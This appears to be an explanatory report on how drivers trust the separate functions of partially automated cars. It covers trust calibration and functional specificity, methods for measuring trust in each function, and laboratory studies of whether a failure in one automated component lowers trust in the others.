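# How drivers trust the separate functions of a partially automated car

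## What does it mean to trust each function of a car separately?

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of an automated system. Many new cars have one function that controls speed and another that steers, and some models also have one that changes lanes. These functions have different capabilities and limitations. A driver with high functional specificity has a separate level of trust in each function, while a driver with low functional specificity trusts or distrusts the car as a whole. Results from laboratory and road studies differ on how finely drivers make this distinction, largely because the studies address different questions.

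### What the functions do on a motorway

The cars in this report have partial driving automation, which is Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The engineering standards body SAE International defines this scale in *J3016 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A car that offers lane centring *or* adaptive cruise control is at Level 1, and a car that does both at the same time is at Level 2 (SAE, 2022). A Level 2 "system" is therefore at least two functions running together, and on many cars the driver can also run one without the other.

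After two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E function by function in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). A driver travelling at 70 mph on a motorway in this car first switches on adaptive cruise control (ACC). ACC holds the driver's chosen speed, slows the car behind a slower vehicle, keeps a set distance and accelerates again when the way is clear. But above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, ACC can brake for a stationary vehicle, but only if the sensors classify it as a hazard. The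 owner's manual gives general warnings about ACC but does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

Next the driver switches on lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. On the Ford it needs visible markings on both sides, and it has limits for narrow lanes and tight curves. Where the paint has worn away, the driver has to steer. Grip matters too. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains the rules under which the European Union and other parties to a United Nations agreement approve Level 2 cars. It requires the manufacturer to specify the sideways acceleration up to which the car will stay in its lane, with a ceiling of 3 m/s² for passenger cars. It also acknowledges that bad weather, different tyres or a sloping road can put the specified figure out of reach. (The United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments to the regulation.)

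When the driver asks for a lane change, for example to pass a lorry, lane change assistance switches on the indicator, moves the car across the line, settles it in the new lane and switches the indicator off. Under the UN rules, the car must have sensors with enough range to the front, side and rear, and it must not start the manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision in its path. The system cannot detect a motorcycle approaching fast from beyond the range of the rear sensors, so the driver still has to look in the mirror. The driver also has to know whether the lane change is legal, because the rules do not require the system to check this when the driver initiates the manoeuvre.

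In all three cases the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. According to the levels chart in SAE Update (2022), the standards body's magazine, drivers "must constantly supervise" these functions and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.

In one of the two crashes, in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph behind a Chevrolet, which changed lanes abruptly to avoid a Honda standing in the centre lane. The Mach-E hit the Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Investigators found no record of braking or steering before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the Mach-E's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and had relied too much on the automation. The Mach-E was in its lane when it struck the Honda, and ACC was also behaving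 as Ford had designed it to at that speed when it did not slow the car. The separate emergency braking function did not respond either.

### Trust and reliance

"Relied too much" describes what the driver did, which is different from how much he or she trusted the car. The standard treatment of this difference is Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Driving on a motorway involves both, because the driver cannot know exactly what the car will do next and a mistake can be fatal.

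Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task, for example by leaving lane centring on. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver may believe that ACC has kept a safe gap all week, come to trust it, and intend to use it on the way home, but then not use it because the traffic leaves no time to set it up. Workload and drivers' confidence in their own skill can also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Reliance also varies in degree, since a driver can leave lane centring on with both hands on the wheel or while reading messages.

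A driver can therefore rely on two functions differently for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB and owns a Level 2 Subaru, gave an example from her own driving in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). She often uses the car's adaptive cruise control but avoids lane centring because she knows that she would get distracted. The reason she gives concerns her own attention, so she could still believe that the steering works very well. Someone who had only a log of which functions she switched on might instead conclude that she trusts the speed control and distrusts the steering.

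### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See then ask when trust is appropriate, and they name several ways it can fail to match what the automation can do.

**Calibration** is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points above it show overtrust, and points below it show what Lee and See call distrust or, more neutrally, undertrust. Lee and See connect these errors with two kinds of bad reliance that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described in 1997. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not, and undertrust can lead to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them.

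**Resolution** is how far trust changes when capability changes. If a function goes from poor to excellent and a driver's trust barely changes, resolution is low. People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some participants and relatively little for others.

**Temporal specificity** is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. Trust with low temporal specificity follows only long-term changes, while trust with high temporal specificity also follows momentary ones. For example, a driver whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust the Ford's ACC less to handle a stationary car when driving at 70 mph than at 60. But the driver would need to know about a threshold that the manual does not specifically mention.

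**Functional specificity**, in Lee and See's words, "describes the differentiation of functions, subfunctions, and modes of automation." A person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular subfunctions and modes when functional specificity is high, and the capability of the entire system when it is low.

The definition assumes that automation has layers. In a diagram of their model, Lee and See list four levels of detail: system, function, sub-function and mode. On the Ford, the system would be BlueCruise, Ford's name for the whole package, and ACC would be a function within it. Keeping a gap to a moving vehicle and braking for a stationary one could count as two sub-functions of ACC. The modes would be hands-free and hands-required driving. Hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways and up to 80 mph, and the car switches to hands-required mode if the driver accelerates beyond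 that. A driver could distinguish well at one level and poorly at another, for example by trusting ACC and lane centring to different degrees without noticing that ACC treats moving and stationary cars differently.

Lee and See think the levels matter because of research on people. Psychologists have found no reliable relationship between a person's trust in others generally and their trust in a particular individual, and employees' trust in a supervisor depends on different things from their trust in the organisation. This evidence is only suggestive for cars, because ACC and lane centring share a dashboard and a brand name, whereas a supervisor is plainly a separate person.

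The kind of information drivers have may also affect how specific their trust can be. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). A driver who has watched ACC brake smoothly fifty times has performance information about ACC but none about lane changes. A driver who trusts the car because its maker has a good name is relying on something closer to purpose, which applies equally to every function. Lee and See suggest that people may need specific information at each level of detail before their trust becomes highly specific.

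### An invented example with three functions

Suppose we could score each function's capability and one driver's trust in it, both out of 100. The numbers below are made up.

| Function | Capability | Trust | Trust minus capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| Lane centring | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Lane change assistance | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 0 |

This driver undertrusts ACC by 15 points and overtrusts lane change assistance by 20, but the errors cancel out, so a researcher who compared only the averages would find the driver perfectly calibrated. The driver ranks the functions in the right order, so functional specificity is not zero. But trust varies by only 10 points across the functions, while capability varies by 45.

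The two large errors have different consequences. A driver who undertrusts ACC may switch it off in steady traffic that it would have handled well. This disuse deprives the driver of some comfort and perhaps a more consistent gap to the car in front. The loss is usually small, since a driver who supervises ACC properly has to watch the road anyway.

Overtrust in lane change assistance is more dangerous, because it affects when the driver checks. A driver who expects the car to have looked may not glance at the mirror until the car has begun to move across. If a motorcycle is closing at 30 mph, a two-second delay shortens the gap by about 27 metres. The driver may still intervene, but late. Neither outcome is certain, because trust does not fully determine reliance. Someone who overtrusts lane change assistance but never uses it is in no danger from it.

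No general message about the car could correct this driver's trust. Suppose a stern warning lowers trust in every function by 20 points. Trust in lane change assistance falls to 50, which is right, but trust in ACC falls to 60, now 35 points too low, and trust in lane centring falls to 55, now 25 points too low. The driver needs to learn something specific to lane changes and be able to apply it only to them.

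A plain average also treats the functions as equally important, which they may not be. A lane change lasts seconds and ACC can run for hours, but a bad lane change can matter more than hours of ACC. When researchers ask drivers how much they trust "the car", nobody knows in advance how much weight drivers give each function, or whether they average the functions at all.

### Whether specific trust has to be correct

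Researchers define functional specificity differently. In *Team at Your Service*, a study that gave parts of a car separate voices, Wintersberger (2023) describes it as the degree to which operators can "successfully calibrate their trust toward different subsystems." This definition includes how accurate the trust is, whereas Lee and See treat calibration as a separate property.

A second imaginary driver has the same car, but their trust is 50 for ACC, 80 for lane centring and 95 for lane change assistance. The average is again 75. This driver distinguishes sharply between the functions, but trusts the best one least and the worst one most. By Wintersberger's wording, functional specificity is low because the trust is badly calibrated. By Lee and See's wording, it seems high because the driver's trust attaches to particular functions. Lee and See are not entirely consistent, since they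 also describe high functional specificity as trust that "reflects" the capabilities of the parts, and this driver's trust does not. Still, they list good calibration, high resolution and high specificity as separate goals, which would be odd if one already included another.

It seems better to use separate terms for these two problems, so that it is clear which one a driver has. The driver with the reversed ranking needs correct facts about each function. A driver who rates every function 75 may first need to learn that the functions are separate.

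The word "subsystem" can also cause confusion, because it can refer to much larger units than ACC and lane centring. ADAPT's *New Research Investigates Multi-Agent Speech Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a research centre's account of an earlier paper from the same project, gives the driving automation and the infotainment system as examples of the parts with separate voices. A driver who trusted the automation far more than the infotainment system would count as highly specific in such a study, even if they made no distinction between the braking and steering functions.

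## How can trust in separate functions be measured?

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they ask drivers about it or infer it from what drivers do. Most instruments measure trust in an automated system as a whole. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview by researchers at six universities and BMW, recommends deciding in advance whether a study is about calibration, resolution, temporal specificity or functional specificity. It also recommends defining exactly what participants are supposed to trust. For functional specificity, researchers need to ask about each function by name, because they can't split a score for "the car" into scores for its functions afterwards.

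### Asking drivers about each function

The simplest method is to ask for one rating per function. A researcher asks "How much do you trust the adaptive cruise control?" on a scale from 0 to 100, and then asks the same about lane centring. This takes seconds, and drivers can answer aloud while driving. Each rating applies to one function if the driver knows which function does what. If a driver believes that adaptive cruise control also steers, the rating will reflect trust in both functions.

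The overview accepts single-item ratings only where there is no alternative, and calls for follow-up studies to confirm their results. One reason is that a single answer contains some random variation. If a driver answers 70 before lunch and 64 afterward, the researcher cannot tell whether trust fell. This is easier to judge with several items on the same subject, because the researcher can check whether the answers change together.

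The most widely used multi-item questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. To measure trust by function, a researcher can replace "the system" with the name of the function and repeat the scale for each one. Rating three functions before and after a drive requires 72 answers per person, and some participants will get bored and start giving every statement the same rating.

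*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) validated the full scale and then a three-item version, which would cut the 72 answers to 18. In the first study, 270 people each read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. For the self-driving car, scores on the full scale differed by 1.6 standard deviations between the good and bad versions, a very large difference. Scores on the short version also varied with trustworthiness in two later studies. But each person in the first study rated only one system, so the result doesn't show whether one driver can use the scale to distinguish between two functions running at the same time in the same car.

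The choice of scale may also affect results. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose). The paper reanalysed four flight-simulator experiments with 129 students and found that the two scales were only weakly related. If one study finds a difference in trust between functions and another does not, the reason could be that they used different scales.

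A driver may think that ACC performs better than lane centring but give both the same score for purpose. Adding together the scores for the three bases of trust would then dilute a real difference in performance-based trust, so it seems better to report them separately.

The same word on a trust scale can mean different things for different functions. "Reliable" might mean that ACC brakes smoothly, but that lane change assistance finds a gap at all. Before comparing average scores, researchers should therefore check for measurement equivalence, meaning that the items relate to trust in the same way for both functions. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* tested another scale and found evidence of equivalence across two tasks. A study of ACC and lane centring would still need its own check, because that result covers only one scale and one pair of tasks.

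### Asking about a particular moment

Situational trust scales measure how much a driver trusts the automation in specific circumstances, such as overtaking in rain. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) used a simple form of this measure. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla on roads near Delft and Rotterdam, and every 40 seconds an experimenter in the back seat asked for a spoken rating. When the automation was on, drivers rated their trust in the automation and their trust in the situation separately.

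Drivers rated their trust in the situation higher than the study's other trust rating, by 8.2% of the scale. Stapel and colleagues think this is because drivers were confident in their own ability to cope. If so, a question that doesn't specify what to trust will partly measure drivers' trust in themselves. Neither rating named a function. Drivers did answer separate questions about ACC and lane centring after the drive, but these were about how comfortable they were using them, which is related to trust but isn't the same thing.

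A researcher can choose situations that mainly test one function, such as closing in on a slow lorry on a straight road for ACC, or an empty bend for lane centring. But this mixes functional specificity with temporal specificity. If trust is lower in the bend, the driver may distrust either lane centring itself or any automation in bends. Asking about both functions in both situations would separate these explanations. The researcher also has to decide when a situation starts and ends, and according to the overview, there is no agreement on what counts as a situation from the driver's point of view.

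Continuous ratings might avoid this problem, but they are hard to give. Participants in the Corolla also reported perceived risk by squeezing a small sensor with their right thumb. Fifteen occasionally forgot to press it, 15 occasionally pressed late, and only eight reported no difficulty. Asking drivers to keep up two such ratings, one for each function, is probably unrealistic.

### Use and override

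Logs of which functions a driver switches on make it easy to measure the use of each function separately. There is some evidence that use reflects trust. *Which partially automated driving function do drivers prefer?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and colleagues, 2024) found in one of two road studies that drivers' trust was reflected in how much they used the automation. But drivers can avoid a function that they trust, as the NTSB chair may be doing with lane centring.

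The car's design also affects the logs. On the Corolla, lane centring was available only when ACC was on, so drivers could never use it for longer than ACC, whatever they thought of the two functions. ACC also had to be switched on again after the driver braked, while lane centring, once enabled, resumed whenever its conditions were met. Counting activations of each function would therefore make ACC look more popular for purely technical reasons.

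Overrides show more about what the driver does while a function is running. Drivers in the Corolla overrode lane centring 3.1 times per minute, and kept their feet on or above the pedals for 65.8% of the time with ACC on. The first figure clearly relates to steering and the second to speed control, but they have different units, so we can't use them to determine which function the drivers trusted less.

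It is also unclear whether either figure indicates distrust. The Corolla's steering support could not keep the car in its lane without continuous help from the driver, so frequent steering was part of using it properly. A driver may also prefer to keep slightly further from a lorry than lane centring does. Stapel and colleagues found that conflicts between driver and automation did not affect the spoken ratings of trust in the automation. Holding a foot above the brake is part of supervising ACC well, even for a driver who trusts it.

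### Gaze, hands and the body

Drivers who trust automation less tend to watch it more. The overview describes a 2016 experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in highly automated driving, in which people's reported trust in the automation was strongly related to how often they monitored it. Gaze is therefore an appealing way to measure trust without asking drivers questions.

Gaze is hard to assign to a single function, though. Drivers who look at the road ahead see both the distance to the next car and their own car's position in its lane, so they supervise ACC and lane centring at once. Drivers who look in the side mirror just before a lane change are mostly checking whether lane change assistance has missed something, but no similar glance separates supervision of speed control from supervision of steering.

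Comparing gaze between a drive with only ACC on and a drive with only lane centring on gives a limited measure of trust in each function. The driver has to steer in the first drive and control the speed in the second. Both tasks require looking at the road, so a difference in gaze would reflect the work left to the driver as well as trust in the function.

Hand position has a similar problem, and it also illustrates a wider disagreement between questionnaires and behaviour. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) analysed video of 25 drivers who went through eight near-collisions in a simulator. The simulated automation behaved identically for everyone, but some drivers received instructions suited to Level 2 and the others to Level 3, where the driver doesn't have to supervise but must take over on request. The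 researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel) at five moments around each collision alert, and treated higher scores as a sign of lower trust.

Hand position averaged 3.60 in the Level 2 group and 2.45 in the Level 3 group. Scores on two trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups. Hand position was also mostly uncorrelated with the questionnaire scores, and the one significant correlation was in the opposite direction to the one expected, since Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher. Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour may capture aspects of trust that questionnaires do not measure.

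A simpler explanation for the difference in hand position is that the researchers had told the Level 2 group, but not the Level 3 group, to keep their hands on the wheel. Petkac and colleagues list compliance with instructions and the small sample among the study's limitations. With 25 people, the questionnaires could also have missed a real difference between the groups. The study is a good reason to record both kinds of measure, but it is only weak evidence that hand position measures trust better than the questionnaires do.

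To measure functional specificity, researchers also need to know which function a driver's hand position relates to. Hands on the wheel suggest readiness to steer, but in a near-collision, a driver may want to steer because he or she expects the *braking* to fail.

Physiological measures are even less able to identify a specific function. Stapel and colleagues recorded skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. Skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but it stood out from its normal level in fewer than half of them. A signal that often misses risky events can't show which function the driver blamed.

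### Faults in comparing ratings

Ratings remain the easiest way to compare functions directly, but placing them side by side creates errors. If a questionnaire asks about ACC and then immediately about lane centring, a hurried driver may give both much the same rating, which hides functional specificity. Another driver may assume that the researcher expects two different answers and exaggerate a small difference, which makes trust look more function-specific than it is.

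Randomising the order of the functions and putting them on separate screens should reduce both errors. A better check is to ask some drivers about only one function. If they rate lane centring at 75 on average, and drivers who have just rated ACC rate it at 65, the ACC question is affecting the answer.

A more basic limitation is that a trust rating is not a probability. A driver who rates ACC 80 out of 100 may mean "I trust it a lot, but nothing deserves 100," rather than that they expect it to fail one time in five. If ACC succeeds 99% of the time, the 19-point difference does not measure undertrust, because the two scales are unrelated.

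Many studies don't measure capability, because doing so takes much more work than handing out a questionnaire. Trust in ACC may be 10 points higher than trust in lane centring, but without knowing how well each function works, nobody can say whether 10 points is too much, too little or about right. The overview says that researchers in this field more often assess calibration by judgement than quantify it, and defends this because an assessment gives more insight into how and why people use automation. Judgement may be reasonable for deciding whether a driver should have been watching the road at a given moment, but it isn't enough to tell whether a difference in trust between two functions is the right size.

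Testing what drivers know about a function can help explain why they trust it too much. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 102 owners of cars with driver assistance and 262 non-owners about their knowledge of ACC and lane-keeping support and their trust in them. But knowledge tests can't show on their own whether trust is calibrated, because that also requires measuring how well the car performs.

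### Does trust differ as much as capability?

The term "functional specificity" is often used for two different questions. One is whether a driver's trust differs between functions as much as the functions' capabilities do. The other is whether trust in one function stays the same when only another function changes. This report introduces the two ratios below to keep these questions separate, and they are not established measures.

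The **differentiation ratio** answers the first question. For functions A and B, it is:

(trust in A − trust in B) ÷ (capability of A − capability of B)

The driver in the invented example trusted ACC at 80 and lane change assistance at 70, while the functions' capabilities were 95 and 50. The difference in trust divided by the difference in capability is 10/45, or 0.22, so this driver's trust reflects less than a quarter of the real difference. A ratio of 1 means that the two differences are equal, and a ratio of 0 means that the driver trusts both functions equally. A ratio above 1 means that the driver exaggerates the difference in capability. The driver with the reversed ranking, who trusted ACC at 50 and lane change assistance at 95, has a ratio of −45/45, or −1.

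A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration. A driver who trusted ACC at 55 and lane change assistance at 10 would have a ratio of 1 while undertrusting both by 40 points. The ratio also becomes unstable when two functions are about equally capable. For ACC and lane centring in the example, it is 5/15, or 0.33, and raising the driver's ACC rating by five points would double it. If the capabilities are equal, the ratio is undefined.

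The largest problem is choosing the unit of capability. Suppose that ACC handles 99.5% of its encounters without help and lane change assistance completes 98% of its manoeuvres. Lane change assistance then fails four times as often as ACC, so a much lower trust rating for it could be quite sensible. But the capability gap is now only 1.5 points, so the same 10-point gap in trust gives a ratio of 6.7, and the driver seems to exaggerate the difference between the functions.

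The ratio therefore has a literal meaning only when both of its parts use the same unit. For example, researchers can ask drivers, "In the next 100 lane changes, how many times would you have to step in?" and then count how many times they actually have to, but this question measures a belief about performance rather than trust itself. With ordinary trust ratings, the ratio is still useful for comparing two groups who drove the same car and used the same scale, for example to see whether training moved one group closer to the real ranking.

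### Different averages, correlated ratings

Even without capability data, studies can appear to contradict each other. One study reports that drivers trust ACC more than lane centring, which seems to indicate high functional specificity. Another reports that ratings of the two functions correlate strongly, which seems to indicate low specificity. An example with five invented drivers shows how both findings can be true of the same data.

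| Driver | Trust in ACC | Trust in lane centring | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| 2 | 81 | 73 | 8 |
| 3 | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| 4 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Every driver trusts ACC more, and this difference between the functions produces a 10-point gap between the averages. The correlation between the two columns is still 0.99, because drivers also differ from each other in ways that affect both ratings. Some trust technology more in general or like the upper end of rating scales, so they rate both functions highly.

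A high correlation of this kind therefore doesn't show that drivers see the functions as one system. It also doesn't show what would happen to trust in lane centring if ACC failed, because the table doesn't record changes over time. Repeated ratings from the same driver are more useful for that, because looking only at changes in the ratings removes each driver's general level of trust.

### Does trust in one function follow a failure in another?

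**Spillover** answers the second question. When function A changes and function B does not, it is:

(change in trust in B) ÷ (change in trust in A)

Suppose the driver from the invented example is on a clear road when ACC brakes hard for no reason, three times in ten minutes. Lane centring works as before. Trust in ACC falls from 80 to 50, a change of −30. Trust in lane centring was 75 before the braking, and the spillover depends on how it changes afterwards.

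| Trust in lane centring afterwards | Change | Spillover | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | Component-specific |
| 60 | −15 | 0.5 | Partly system-wide |
| 45 | −30 | 1 | Fully system-wide |
| 81 | +6 | −0.2 | Contrast |

In a component-specific pattern, a failure of adaptive cruise control (ACC) affects drivers' trust only in ACC. In a fully system-wide pattern, their trust in ACC and lane centring falls equally. In a contrast pattern, lane centring looks better to them beside the faulty ACC than it did before.

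Spillover is meaningful only if trust in ACC changed. If a driver barely noticed the braking and lowered their rating of ACC by one point and of lane centring by four, the resulting spillover of 4 would just be noise. It is therefore better to average the changes across drivers before dividing, and to report both changes next to the ratio. Drivers who start with very little trust in lane centring are also a problem, because their ratings have little room to fall.

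The faults in questionnaires also affect this test. The measured spillover will rise if a driver copies the ACC answer onto the next line and fall if a driver exaggerates the differences between functions.

A driver can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a driver rates trust in ACC at 90 and in lane change assistance at 45, and the functions' capabilities are 95 and 50. The differentiation ratio is a perfect 1. If ACC then fails and the driver lowers both ratings by 20 points, the spillover is 1. Another driver rates both functions at 75, for a differentiation ratio of 0, but lowers only the ACC rating after the same failure, for a spillover of 0. Researchers cannot distinguish these patterns of change by comparing average ratings after an ordinary drive, and an experiment that reports only the effect of a failure gives them little information about how well drivers ranked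 the functions beforehand.

### A minimal study design

To answer both questions, researchers need to measure how reliably each function works before they measure drivers' trust. They run ACC and lane centring through a fixed set of situations many times and count how often each one needs a driver to step in. They then introduce the fault in ACC and repeat the tests, because sudden braking in a bend might also disturb the steering. If it does, lane centring has changed too, and a fall in trust in it is not spillover.

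Participants then need to drive enough for their trust to stabilize. In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, described in the overview, 15 people drove with ACC ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and became stable only after the fifth. Most simulator studies last about two hours per participant, so they may measure trust while it is still rising.

For the same reason, the study needs a randomly assigned control group that never experiences the fault. Suppose that practice raises both ratings in the control group by five points over the same period. In the group with the fault, trust in ACC falls by 30 points and trust in lane centring by 15. Relative to the control group, the falls are 35 and 20, so the spillover is 0.57 rather than 0.5.

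Participants rate each function before and after the fault begins, with the functions in random order and on separate screens. They rate their trust on a short validated scale and say how many interventions they expect to make, a number the researchers can compare directly with the tests of the car. A few participants rate only lane centring, so that the researchers can check whether also asking about ACC affects the lane-centring rating.

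Throughout the drives, the car or simulator records behaviour separately for each function. For ACC, it records how long drivers leave the function on when they are free to choose, how often they brake or accelerate over it, and where they keep their right foot. For lane centring, it records time in use and steering overrides. If the study includes lane change assistance, the researchers can add requests for lane changes, cancelled manoeuvres and mirror glances before the car changes lane. They should compare each behaviour with the same behaviour before the fault and in the control group, so that they don't have to put different behaviours, such as steering corrections and resting a foot on the brake, on a common scale.

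## Do people lump subsystems together in laboratory tasks?

When one subsystem fails, people may lose trust in only that component (a component-specific strategy) or in the whole system (a system-wide strategy). Lopez (2022) calls the question of which strategy people use unresolved in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, a study of smart-home voices. Researchers have mostly looked for these strategies outside cars, by asking people to watch gauges or supervise simulated drones. Most found system-wide trust, but the earliest experiments and a recent one with fighter pilots did not. Nearly all of this work is about whether a failure in one component affects trust in the others, and it provides little evidence on whether people rank different components correctly in the first place.

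### The pasteurisation plant

In two studies, published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run each of its three subsystems (two pumps and a heater) automatically or by hand. Their trust rose steadily as they gained experience of a plant running at about 75–80% efficiency. When Lee and Moray introduced faults of various sizes, trust fell and then recovered fairly soon. Trust in one subsystem changed independently of trust in the others, which is the component-specific pattern.

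### Two, four and eight gauges

Keller and Rice used a much simpler task in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and got the opposite result. They asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while tracking a moving target on a screen, as if flying an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had an automated aid that advised them whether something had failed.

Later researchers usually trace the idea of system-wide trust to the pair's journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Rice, Winter and colleagues describe the experiment in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it. An unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one beside it, which researchers call "contagion" or the "pull-down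 effect". Rice and colleagues list as limitations the small sample from one university and the use of only two gauges, which meant that the unreliable aid made up half the system.

Rice and Geels addressed the last of these problems in 2010 by using four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the tracking task and made the imperfect aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. The pattern was still system-wide. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then doubled the gauges to eight for *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). One aid was either 100% or 70% reliable, and participants still grouped the aids.

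The eight-gauge result is the most surprising, because one bad aid among eight barely lowers the average reliability. If one aid of two is 75% reliable and the other is perfect, the pair gives correct advice 87.5% of the time. If one aid of eight is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, the set is correct 96.25% of the time. A person who responded only to the overall error rate should react much less to the bad aid in the larger set. Spillover may have been smaller with eight gauges, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

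The type of error also mattered. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used the same arrangement of one 70% reliable aid and seven perfect ones. They separated two behaviours that the psychologist Joachim Meyer had distinguished. *Compliance* is acting when the aid reports a failure. *Reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense, is doing nothing when the aid reports nothing. Both false alarms and misses affected how people used the seven perfect aids, and false alarms did more damage on both measures, although one might expect false alarms to damage only compliance and misses to damage only reliance.

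### Agreeing with an aid and trusting it

The gauge experimenters mostly inferred trust from behaviour, especially from how often participants agreed with each aid. Agreement is easy to count, and an experimenter who knows that an aid is perfect can score every disagreement with it as a mistake.

But agreement can fall without any change in trust. Suppose a participant notices that the first gauge's aid is often wrong and decides to read every gauge themselves, because one rule is easier to follow than several. They will sometimes misread the second gauge and overrule its aid when it was right. Their agreement with the second aid then falls, even though they may trust it as much as before. A fall in agreement is therefore good evidence that a fault in one aid changes how people use the others, but weaker evidence that it changes how much people trust them.

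Rice and colleagues had the reverse problem in 2016, because they measured ratings but not behaviour. In their first study, 94 Americans read about a four-hour flight. In one version of the story, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor. A second study asked 120 people to imagine driving a rental car whose low-fuel warning light came on when the tank was nearly full. They rated the warning light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

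Trust fell after the failure in both studies, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.37 for the aircraft and 0.33 for the car. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.14 large. However, those figures combine all five ratings, including the one for the failed device, so they overstate how far distrust spread. Participants lost some trust in devices that had nothing to do with the fault, but the size of the fall differed significantly between devices (partial eta squared of 0.29 and 0.30), so they did not treat the devices as a single unit.

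Rice and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics that predict system-wide trust. The only significant predictor was how negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail, which explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the other devices on the aircraft and 18% in the car. Age, gender, income and familiarity with automation were not significant predictors.

Nobody gave ratings before the failure, which weakens this finding. Rice and colleagues calculated each person's "loss" by comparing their rating with the average in the group that read about no failure. Someone who has always distrusted machines would therefore appear to have lost a lot of trust. People who dislike automation failures may simply trust automation less to begin with.

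Imagined failures are convenient to study, and researchers have used the oxygen-mask story several times. Winter, Rice and Reid gave it to European participants in 2014 and found lower trust in all the devices. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave it to 392 people in the United States and India. But participants who read one paragraph about a plane have no experience of its other components, such as the landing gear, and learn only that something on board is broken. These studies therefore can't show how a failure affects trust when a person has watched the other components work.

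### Telling people which component is at fault

People may lump components together because they don't know which one is failing. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) tested whether telling them helps, using four gauges whose aids were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but their rates of agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

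In a more realistic test, described in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) asked participants to supervise four drones that flew themselves to targets and labelled each target "enemy" or "friendly". Details are in the project's final report to the US Air Force, *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022). The 161 participants, all students, could accept each label without checking it or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were perfect, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half the conditions gave students each drone's accuracy rate in advance and feedback after every response, and the other half gave neither.

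Without this information, students with one bad drone gave all four drones about the same trust rating and checked their photographs about equally often. With it, they rated the bad drone lower than the others. According to Shaw, information made the biggest difference to rated trust. Students' accuracy improved only slightly, and the pull-down effect on performance remained.

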